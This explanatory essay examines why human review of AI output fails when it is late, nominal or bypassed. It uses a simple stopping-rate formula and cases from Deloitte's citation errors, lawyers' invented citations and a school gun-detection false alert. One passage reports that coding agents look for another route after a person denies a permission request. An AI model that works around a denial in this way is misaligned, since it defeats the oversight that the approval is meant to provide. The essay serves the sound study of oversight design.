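# Why human review that comes too late, or is bypassed, fails to protect organisations using AI

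## What human review must do to prevent harm

Human review is a person's examination of an AI system's output or proposed action to decide whether it goes ahead. Many organisations rely on it as their main defence against AI mistakes, and some laws require it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act makes effective human oversight a primary way of reducing risk. The reasoning is that AI systems make errors, a competent person will notice some of them, and an error noticed in time does no damage. Most of the difficulty is in noticing the errors and doing so in time.

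### A payment and its point of no return

Suppose a company uses an AI system to help pay its suppliers. An invoice arrives by email. The system reads it, matches it to a purchase order and drafts a payment of £18,400 to an account. A clerk opens the draft, compares it with the invoice and presses "approve". The bank then sends the money.

Suppose the invoice is a forgery. Until the bank releases the money, the clerk can prevent the loss by refusing the payment. Afterwards the company can ask for the money back and may recover some of it, but it cannot count on that. The release is the point of no return, the step after which an action's harm can no longer be fully undone. An email reaches this point when it is sent, while a deleted file with a good backup may not reach it for weeks. The organisation chart is a poor guide to where this point is. If the bank collects approved payments every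 hour and a supervisor checks the day's list at five o'clock, most of the payments have already gone by the time the supervisor reviews them.

The clerk's approval in this example is a gate, meaning that the system must be technically unable to proceed without a recorded approval. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend a strict separation between generation and authorisation, in which the AI model only proposes an action and something outside the model permits it. If the AI system holds the bank login and is merely instructed to ask the clerk first, there is no gate, because the system can still act without approval.

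### Approving actions and supervising an agent

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or changing records, as well as producing text. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes it as a language model joined to an "action layer" of tools and connected services. The user sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, so the user hands over some judgement along with the work.

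*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of autonomy for banks and other financial firms, in which the person's role changes from tier to tier. On tier T2, a person approves every material action and sees which specific resource it will affect. For example, a loan agent gathers credit and income data but pauses before each write to the bank's systems. On tier T4, the agent acts within fixed limits without waiting for approval, software blocks whatever falls outside them, and a person hears about it afterwards. Card-fraud systems work this way, since they accept or decline a purchase within milliseconds. On tier T3, which lies between them, the agent handles the whole task and calls for a person when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. Hsu and colleagues place the risk of T3 in that handoff, as a person won't review a harmful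 action that doesn't trigger a call.

An approver is given a specific question to answer, while a supervisor has to notice, among everything the agent is doing, when something needs a decision. Passi and Singh illustrate how much there can be to watch with Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. When researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart, the agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking the steps would have had to read a log of 7,230 words. Reading the log afterwards may still be worthwhile, because it can show what to fix. But when an action can't be undone, preventing harm requires an approval gate, limits set beforehand, or a supervisor quick enough to interrupt.

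### The share of harmful actions that review stops

How much harm a review prevents depends on three rates. Reach is the share of harmful actions that come before a reviewer ahead of the point of no return. The catch rate is the share of the harmful actions put before a reviewer that the reviewer recognises as harmful. The stopping rate is the share of recognised harmful actions that the reviewer's decision actually stops. Then:

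**share of harmful actions stopped = reach × catch rate × stopping rate**

The formula holds by definition. Let N be the number of harmful actions, R the number that reach a reviewer in time, C the number the reviewer recognises and S the number stopped as a result. Reach is R/N, the catch rate is C/R and the stopping rate is S/C. Multiplying the three rates cancels R and C and leaves S/N, the share of harmful actions that are stopped. Each later rate is a share of the actions counted in the previous step, so the formula does not require the rates to be independent.

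Suppose the company's system drafts 1,000 harmful payments over some years, such as duplicates and payments on forged invoices or to wrong accounts. The clerk sees 900 of them before the money leaves, recognises 540 as harmful, and stops 513. The share stopped is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.51. The other 487 payments go out, even though none of the three rates looks alarming by itself. The table shows what happens when one rate falls to 0.05 and the other two stay the same.

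| State of the review | Reach | Catch rate | Stopping rate | Stopped, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 513 |
| Late or bypassed | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.95 | about 29 |
| Nominal | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | about 43 |
| Informal | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 27 |

Late review lowers reach, as when the clerk gets the list after the bank has collected the payments. Bypassing review also lowers reach, for instance when anyone can change a supplier's account number without a second person seeing it. Nominal review, which exists on paper or as a signature or click without real examination, lowers the catch rate. For example, the clerk signs for 300 payments at once without opening any of them. The stopping rate falls when the reviewer's judgement is informal. The clerk may spot the forgery and write a worried message to a manager, but the payments can go out before the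 manager replies.

The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. With a reach of 0.05, a clerk who recognised every forgery and could always block it would still stop only 50 payments in 1,000, so a company whose review comes too late gains almost nothing by training its reviewers. In the first row, the smallest factor is the catch rate. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 would bring the total to 684 payments stopped, whereas a perfect stopping rate would bring it only to 540.

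Refusing an agent's request may not reliably stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests for permission, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a person denies a request. A refusal that blocks one command may therefore still let the agent reach the same result with another.

The formula counts a £50 error and a £5 million error alike, unless one weights the actions by their cost. It also leaves out wrongful refusals, so a clerk who rejected every payment would score perfectly but ruin the company's relations with its suppliers. The arithmetic is exact, but in practice the rates tend to affect each other. The obvious way to raise reach is to send everything to the clerk, which can lower the catch rate.

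Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the last problem as a constraint that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. A clerk with six hours a day can review 72 payments if a proper check takes five minutes. If the AI system starts drafting 240, the clerk must either spend only 90 seconds on each or skip most of them. Naito presents the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When promotion leaves examiners fewer hours per application, they search less, grant more, and grant patents of lower average validity. An organisation may not notice when its reviews get worse, because it sees only the errors its reviewers detect.

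### Why reviewers miss harmful actions

Reviewers need sustained attention as well as time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people with the work they do worst. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate whatever they can, leaving the operator mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

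Bainbridge also describes a problem that better concentration cannot fix. The company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, but then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing the job well. When the computer processes more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The skills the operator needs to take over also fade from lack of use.

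Not all of this applies to the payments clerk. The half-hour figure concerns a quiet display, while the clerk faces a steady queue, which is closer to the log. The clerk can also check an invoice against a purchase order, so the task is far from impossible. Bainbridge's argument is strongest where the reviewer has nothing independent to compare the output with.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a clerk sees no fraud warning and looks no further. In a commission error, the person follows the system's advice despite contrary evidence, such as an account number that differs from the one on file. Green cites a study of live facial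 recognition in London in which police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. Training helps somewhat, but in experiments the bias has persisted even when people were explicitly told to verify the output.

Approval fatigue is a decline in attention when a person has to approve many mostly harmless actions. It builds with repetition, unlike automation bias, which can affect the first item a person reviews. It has become a familiar problem with coding agents, whose permission prompts each ask a person to approve one action before it runs. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that their own agent's prompts lead people to "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Users accept 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure does not measure the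 catch rate, because most of the commands are probably safe and deserve approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* provides more direct evidence from practitioners, who described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same drift in public records of code review. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The size of the changes stayed flat, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so a general softening of standards does not explain the result. Better AI code might explain it, since all four of the main agents received updates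 during 2025 and the study had no direct measure of code quality. Yu and colleagues interpret the drop in comments as a sign of habit, but better code would also attract fewer comments. The study makes approval fatigue plausible in real work but does not show that the reviewers missed more faults.

### Preventing harm and absorbing blame

Green surveyed 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies still make it easier to adopt a flawed system, because everyone can point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, that person is blamed. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition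 match, the city's police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

Some evidence, including some that Green reports, suggests that human review can work. Staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors, and experiments suggest that people do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. Green accepts that research may improve oversight further. Most of his evidence comes from predictions about people, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, where a reviewer has no record, such as an invoice, to check the prediction against. His survey therefore gives more reason to doubt untested review than to conclude that review cannot work.

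The Detroit case also shows that review can protect an organisation in two ways. It can prevent the harm, so that the forged invoice goes unpaid. It can also shield the organisation from blame and cost after the harm, because a signature suggests that the company took care, or that any carelessness was the clerk's. Passi and Singh use the terms "moral crumple zone" and "liability sponge" for people in the clerk's position, who absorb responsibility for failures that others shaped.

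The formula measures only prevention. A review with a catch rate of zero can still produce a signature for every payment. The signature may be useful in a dispute, although some regulators do not count a rubber stamp as human involvement, but it will not recover the £18,400. An organisation that mainly wants the signature has little reason to find out its catch rate. Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm that relies on human oversight, a government agency would have to publish evidence that people can perform that oversight, and would also have to win public approval for its case.

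## AI errors found after delivery at Deloitte and in court filings

In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department that cited books that did not exist. Deloitte had trained the team to check AI output against its sources, and told the government that staff had reviewed the output before using it. An outside academic found the errors after the report was made public. Lawyers have also submitted AI-generated errors to courts many times, including at firms with written rules against it.

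### What Deloitte delivered

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automates penalties for people on welfare who miss their obligations. The department wanted independent assurance that the system followed the law and its own policy. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte had to deliver a Statement of Assurance and a Final Report, which it dated 18 June and 4 July 2025. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, say the report was published in July. But the department's secretary gave the date as 14 August, in a statement quoted by Johnson (2025) in *Deloitte to part repay government over dodgy AI report*.

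On 22 August a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* asked the department about several references that did not seem to exist. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, had spotted the problem. Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Rudge noticed a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field.

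Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom-of-information law show the extent of the errors in Deloitte's Final Report. Six footnotes cited one invented Crawford book, with page numbers, and a seventh cited another. The report also cited a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams and gave an article by Terry Carney a false title. It attributed two sentences to a judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 case about automated welfare debts. The judge's orders contain neither those sentences nor the paragraphs Deloitte cited for them, 25 and 26. The case number in the report belongs to an unrelated migration dispute.

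Deloitte sent corrected documents on 26 September, and the department posted them a week later. In the new methodology section, Deloitte disclosed that its team had used a set of tools built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Rudge called this a confession and told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done the core analysis.

The disclosed tools analysed the welfare system's code, which the department had agreed to. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), however, Deloitte traced the false references to a later step, when the team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house AI tool, to "complete and format citations" and to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case just before issuing the documents. Deloitte mentioned the code tools but neither of these uses when it listed the September changes in letters released by the Department of Employment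 and Workplace Relations (2025). Readers of the corrected report therefore learned about a use of AI that nobody has shown to have caused the errors. The false references are weak evidence that the code analysis was wrong, but they are a fair reason to want it checked.

The department had not known the cause either. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote to Deloitte on 8 September that the firm had never told the department that AI was behind the errors. She also demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and Deloitte repaid it.

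### What the reviewers checked before delivery

Deloitte has given two accounts of its own review. On 2 September it told the finance department that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its policies, and that this had "corrected some errors" but missed others. On 14 October its chief executive apologised, and Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". In the first account the review took place but caught too few errors, whereas in the second at least part of it was bypassed. Both could be true if someone looked at the output but skipped a further step that policy required. The published record doesn't settle this, because it leaves out who reviewed the citations, how long they had, which errors they corrected and whether anyone opened a source.

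The reviewers could have compared the citations with the complete source list, which the team had given the AI tool along with the draft citations. Any title in the output that was not on the list should have stood out, unless the list already contained the invented titles. Deloitte has not explained whether it did. The firm classed the AI step as a "publishing related" task, which suggests, but does not establish, that the reviewers checked only the formatting. A formatting check would not expose an invented book whose citation followed the style guide.

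The client's check had this weakness too. On 1 July, three days before delivery, a department official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, including broken links in 11 footnotes. The invented works were probably in the same draft, since the footnote numbers match those in the published report and the June statement had already cited the Crawford book. But the invented works had no links, so a check for broken links could not find them. Under the schedule, the department then had until the end of the next day to comment, and Deloitte had one more day to deal with edits and formatting.

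After the journalist's enquiry, department staff tried to find each work cited in the Final Report and marked more than 40 entries for review. Many had minor faults, such as a wrong year or a missing co-author, but beside the Adams article the checker wrote that it "does not exist". Rudge's expertise helped, but ordinary staff with a search engine could have found the same problem in July if someone had asked them to look for the works. The staff also missed errors themselves. They noticed in footnote 79 that Deloitte had given an ombudsman's report the wrong number, but marked a citation with the same wrong number "accurate" in footnote 85.

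### Invented citations in court

Lawyers' filings provide many more examples, because opponents read them closely and judges publish what they find. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinations, the false material AI models sometimes invent. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

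Charlotin's total in *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Many of the people involved were representing themselves, so no firm's review failed in those cases. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Above all, the database contains only errors that somebody caught and a court then discussed. Nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed, so the database can't show what share are caught. Charlotin doesn't regard the total as large, "all things considered".

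### A firm with a checking rule

Butler Snow, a large law firm in the American South, had an AI policy dating from June 2023. That same month, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely known case involving AI errors in a court filing. The policy required lawyers to get written approval to use generative AI and to verify its output independently, as EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* explains.

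Butler Snow was defending Jefferson Dunn, a former head of Alabama's prison system, against a suit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. Matthew Reeves, a partner, used ChatGPT to find cases for two motions about discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. He did not check the results. Legal AI Governance counted five false citations in the motions filed with the court. Five lawyers had signed the motions, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

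Johnson's lawyers looked up the cases and told the court in May 2025 that they appeared to be fabricated. Judge Anna Manasco searched for them too, "to no avail", and ordered the firm and its lawyers to explain why she should not punish them. Law360's *Butler Snow Calls Bogus AI Citations An 'Isolated Event'* reports that the firm's lawyers appeared at a hearing on 21 May and that the firm filed corrected motions two days later. The firm also began reviewing its other filings in Alabama's federal courts and the regional appeals court, and hired another law firm, Morgan Lewis, to check citations.

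In her 23 July ruling, *Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025), Manasco treated the fabrication of legal authority as serious misconduct. She removed three lawyers from the case: Reeves, a colleague who had helped draft the motions, and the head of their practice group. She also referred them to their bar regulators and ordered them to disclose the decision to their clients. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that she wanted "more than a fine and reprimand" because the firm had warned its lawyers repeatedly. But she found that Butler Snow itself had acted reasonably. The policy helped the firm defend its conduct afterwards, though it had not kept the false citations out of court.

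Butler Snow's written rule depended on Reeves to ask for approval and then verify the cases. It was not an enforced check, because the motions could still go to court when neither happened. The other signatories were poorly placed to make up for this. A finished motion doesn't show which citations came from ChatGPT, and a colleague who assumes the drafter has checked them has little reason to look them up again. Opposing counsel is a good reviewer because they have to read the cited cases to answer the motion, and they gain a great deal if one turns out to be false. However, they see the motion only after it has been filed.

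A lawyer whose job includes checking a brief can still run out of time to do it. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with false authorities. One of them, the local counsel, told the court that the brief had arrived at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

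A second review can also miss errors. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a well-known New York law firm, apologised to a judge for a motion containing AI-invented material. Its lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policy, and a secondary review had missed the false citations, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The motion contained 42 inaccuracies, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*, and opposing counsel found the invented material. An enforced approval step could have stopped Reeves's unapproved motions, but it would not have stopped this one if the reviewer had signed without looking up the cases.

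### What a check costs

According to Deloitte's records, the department forwarded the journalist's questions at 1.41 pm on 22 August, and by 8.35 pm Deloitte had sent back a letter with replacements for 11 footnotes. Deloitte therefore confirmed the errors, found substitutes and wrote the letter in about seven hours, though the number of people involved is unknown.

Checking that a work exists is much quicker than replacing it. Suppose a junior consultant costs A$200 an hour and needs ten minutes to find a source and confirm that it supports the text. Each check then costs about A$33, and checking all 141 footnotes in the Final Report costs A$4,700. The refund was 21 times that. (Both the hourly cost and the ten minutes are assumptions.)

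The comparison somewhat overstates the value of checking, because most reports would not have led to a refund. Counting only the refund, a full check of every report pays for itself only if about one in 21 would otherwise fail this badly. But a one-minute search for each title would have exposed the Crawford books and the Adams article. These searches would cost A$470 for the whole report and pay for themselves if they prevented one such refund in about 200 reports. Besides the refund, Deloitte paid for a second review under its chief risk officer, and by December 2025 the finance department was reconsidering the firm's place on the list of approved government suppliers, as Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports.

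Checking Butler Snow's five citations, at ten minutes each, would have taken a lawyer 50 minutes. The firm's total spending on the hearing, the outside lawyers and the search through its past filings is not public, but it must have been many times the cost of those 50 minutes.

When a lawyer files AI output without checking it, some of the cost of checking falls on the opponents, unless they can recover it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case in which a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. They had tried to collect from the lawyer directly but got what the judge called "the runaround".

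### Whether late discovery still helps

Finding the errors after delivery arguably still helped in these cases, because they were corrected and other people learned to be careful. It can help particularly in court, where a false citation does its worst damage if a judge relies on it. An opponent who exposes the citation after filing but before the ruling can prevent that. But the opponent has already spent the time, and the lawyer has already misled the court. The client may come out better than the lawyer, since Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

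Unlike a court filing, Deloitte's report had no opposing party or judge to check it. It stayed on the department's website for seven weeks from 14 August, until the corrected version replaced it. Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings, and the department kept the recommendations. If Deloitte is right, the delay did little damage to welfare policy. But it did damage confidence in the review, and that confidence was a large part of what the department had paid for.

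Corrections made in a hurry can also be wrong. On the day of the first enquiry, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the same journalist asked about the invented *Amato* quotation, and Deloitte eventually had to rewrite its summary of the case. After lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing fake cases in 2026, they filed a corrected brief that contained more of them, Masnick reports.

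The evidence on deterrence is mixed. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison hoped that publicity about the first case would "inoculate a lot of lawyers", but he later called that hope naive (Willison, 2025). *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track* (Halgren) reports that Manasco complained in her order that the usual reprimands and modest fines had not been enough. Yet cases fell in 2026, with Charlotin logging 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, which would make about 200 at that pace, although cases that come to light later could raise the figure. Charlotin gives most of the credit to better AI models and tools. Sanctions may have contributed, but their effect can't be isolated from these counts, which would also fall if the remaining errors were harder to spot.

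Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page health report by Deloitte's Canadian firm and released it in May 2025. Nobody had yet exposed the errors in Deloitte's Australian report, so that case could not have deterred the Canadian errors. It could have prompted someone to recheck other Deloitte reports, but if anyone did, the Canadian errors still did not become public until a local news outlet, *The Independent*, published them in November (Fortune, 2025).

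That discovery led to a change. By January 2026 the province had added safeguards to the templates it uses to invite bids from contractors, according to Canadian Accountant. The best argument for late discovery is probably that a changed procedure can protect the next report, though how much depends on the procedure. Florida changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Reeves was already under a similar duty at Butler Snow when the two motions went to court.

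## A correct review that did not stop the police at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025 an AI system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun. Reviewers recognised the mistake within two minutes and cancelled the alert. Armed police still arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed the student, because the cancellation did not block the phone call that brought them there. The reviewers at Deloitte and Butler Snow, by contrast, missed errors that they could have found.

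### From the alert to the handcuffs

The system, Omnilert, searches school security footage for objects that look like firearms. The county's school district introduced it in 2023 and has a three-year, $2.6 million contract for it, according to The Banner, a local news outlet. On the evening of the alert, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood after football practice.

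Omnilert's monitoring staff were the first people to review the image, and they missed the error. A company spokesperson told The Banner that the staff verified the image and forwarded it "within seconds" because it closely resembled someone holding a gun.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, gives a timeline of what followed. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 the district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a school-safety facilitator from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of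 "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Officers pointed guns at Allen, ordered him to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon, only the crisp bag nearby. Allen said afterwards he had wondered "was I about to die?", according to the AI Incident Database's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025). After the search, the officers looked at the picture from the alert. Several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon, WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports.

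The harm became irreversible when the officers drew their guns. They could take off the handcuffs, but a month later Allen was in therapy and avoiding the benches where he had been sitting, his grandfather told The Banner.

### Two paths from an alert to the police

Under the district's protocol, an alert leads to a police response only if safety staff look at the image, validate the alert and notify the police. If they cancel the alert, nobody does anything further. Principals and some other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness".

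In practice, a principal who received an alert could also start a police response by contacting the school resource officer. This path bypassed the safety staff, so their decision could not block it. For the Kenwood alert, reach and the catch rate were both 100%, because the reviewers saw the false alert in time and recognised it, but the stopping rate was zero.

That zero applies to only one alert. The district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to The Banner's account of a November 2025 report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. Most cancellations must have worked, or the county would have had many more incidents like this one. The second path was always available, but people rarely used it by mistake.

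The Inspector General also examined why the principal, Smith, acted on the alert. Smith received it as a text message, followed a link to the video, then paused and enlarged the image. The Inspector General found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation. Smith told investigators of trying to reach safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the grounds.

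NewsRadio WFLA's *High School Students Sue Over AI System That Flagged Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that the students allege in a later lawsuit that Smith first opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, then sent a screenshot to the resource officer. If so, the cancellation was probably already on the phone when Smith opened the video, so the small screen explains less of the mistake.

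The cancellation was not widely shared within the police department either. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the county police, so someone in the department knew at 7:06 that there was no gun. Eleven minutes later, the precinct still treated the resource officer's call as a report of an armed person. The Inspector General noted that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

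Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Sending an unverified alert to several people raises the chance that one of them acts on it. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of missing the cancellation and calling for a police response, independently of the others. The chance of a needless response is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, with five recipients and 14% with fifteen. The true figures must be far lower, given how rarely this has happened, and the recipients' errors are not independent because they all see the same image. But every extra recipient who can start a response adds some risk, even when the safety staff correctly cancel the alert.

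The best argument for leaving the second path open is that extra recipients could also save lives. If safety staff wrongly cancelled an alert about a real gun, a principal who looked at the picture and called the police would be the last safeguard. This argument would be a stronger defence of what happened at Kenwood if the principal had known about the cancellation and disagreed with it. By Smith's account, Smith made the call without knowing that anyone had already reviewed the alert.

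### Whether the system worked as intended

Omnilert expressed regret but said "the process functioned as intended". The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, argued that the program relies on human verification and had done its job by alerting people who could take a look. The police said their officers had responded appropriately "based on the information provided at the time".

Each of these defences is reasonable for the part of the process it covers. Omnilert passed an image to the district, the district's safety staff judged it correctly, and the patrol officers answered a report of a weapon. But the process failed between the cancellation and the precinct, a step that none of the defences covers.

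The district itself was unsure of the rule for that step. Its spokesperson first told The Banner that Smith had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, but corrected this three days after the incident, explaining that administrators are expected to work directly with the central security staff. If the spokesperson could get the rule wrong, a principal looking at a picture of an apparent gun on a Monday evening could plausibly get it wrong too. District officials told the Inspector General that principals had been trained before the system went live, but they provided no attendance logs to confirm it.

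The alert may also have made the threat look much more likely than it was. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) reports that the alert gave a 90% probability that there was a gun on campus. Yet fewer than 1% of the district's alerts had needed the police. Both figures could be right if the 90% measured only how closely the object resembled a gun, or if most other alerts had much lower scores. But a principal could easily read the 90% as the chance that a student was armed.

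Allen disputed the identification itself, saying that the image police had shown him looked "like a bag of chips". Omnilert's spokesperson maintained that most people would still see a gun in it, but the company declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy. The officers' reaction on the body-camera footage supports Allen, although by then they knew he was unarmed.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspected racial bias. The Inspector General found none, because the software considers moving objects and not a person's race. A comparison of false-alert rates between groups would be stronger evidence, since software can make more errors about some people without using race as an input. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which is a separate question from whether the software is biased.

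Two county councilmen called for a review. "Clearly there is a failure here," Izzy Patoka said, according to ArcaMax. Julian Jones, a former fire chief, said that when something really bad happens there are "multiple failure points". Five days later, after he had reviewed the incident with the district and the police, Jones praised both and agreed with them that staff needed annual retraining.

### Whether retraining closes the second path

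The remedies in the joint statement were instructions to people. The district would add reminders about Omnilert to its annual safety training and have administrators take any concerns straight to senior officials. The police would remind resource officers of their after-hours procedures.

The Inspector General recommended training staff twice a year, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and reviewing how many people receive alerts. The district promised to adopt the recommendations, but the only measures it said were already under way were retraining and reminders.

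Retraining makes a mistaken call less likely, but a principal who still receives unvalidated alerts can bypass the review. The principal has to remember the rule when the stakes seem highest, much as Butler Snow relied on a partner to remember its AI policy. No sensible district would forbid principals to call the police, so it can't rule out a bypass completely. It could make one less likely by withholding alerts until safety staff validate them, or by making a cancellation binding on whoever sends the officers.

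Charles County, also in Maryland, already sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that limiting who sees an alert can prevent miscommunication. Stoddard also reported no false positives in the district. That is encouraging, but it is one official's account of their own, much smaller district, and it doesn't show whether the shorter recipient list made a difference.

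Baltimore County would also struggle to tell whether its retraining had worked. Suppose that staff cancel 1,000 alerts a year and that, before the training, one cancelled alert in 2,000 led to a mistaken police response. (These numbers are assumptions, chosen to fit thousands of alerts and one well-known failure.) The county would then expect one such response every two years. Even if the training had no effect, it would have about a 61% chance of getting through the next year without one, so a year without one would be weak evidence of improvement.

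In November 2025, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, where a search found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025). Either path could have led to that search. If safety staff had validated the alert, a better-trained principal would have made no difference.

On 17 November 2026 Allen and the three friends who were with him sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. They say the police handcuffed and searched all four. According to *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026), their complaint accuses school officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". This seems too strong, because the district had a protocol and its safety staff followed it.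 The students are more convincing in their narrower claim that the procedures were not enough to keep a cancelled alert from producing an armed response.

The plaintiffs want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page. Of those three, communicating cancellations is the most relevant to what went wrong and the one that retraining does least to address.

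A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alerts, but it would also miss more guns. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports that a student injured in a 2025 shooting in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to detect the gunman's weapon. Schools that want a sensitive detector will get false alerts, and the harm these cause will depend largely on what people can do with an alert before anyone has checked it.

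### The Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces also began planning to act on a claim before it had been checked, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, an exclusive for CNN. An intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme had circulated across the military.

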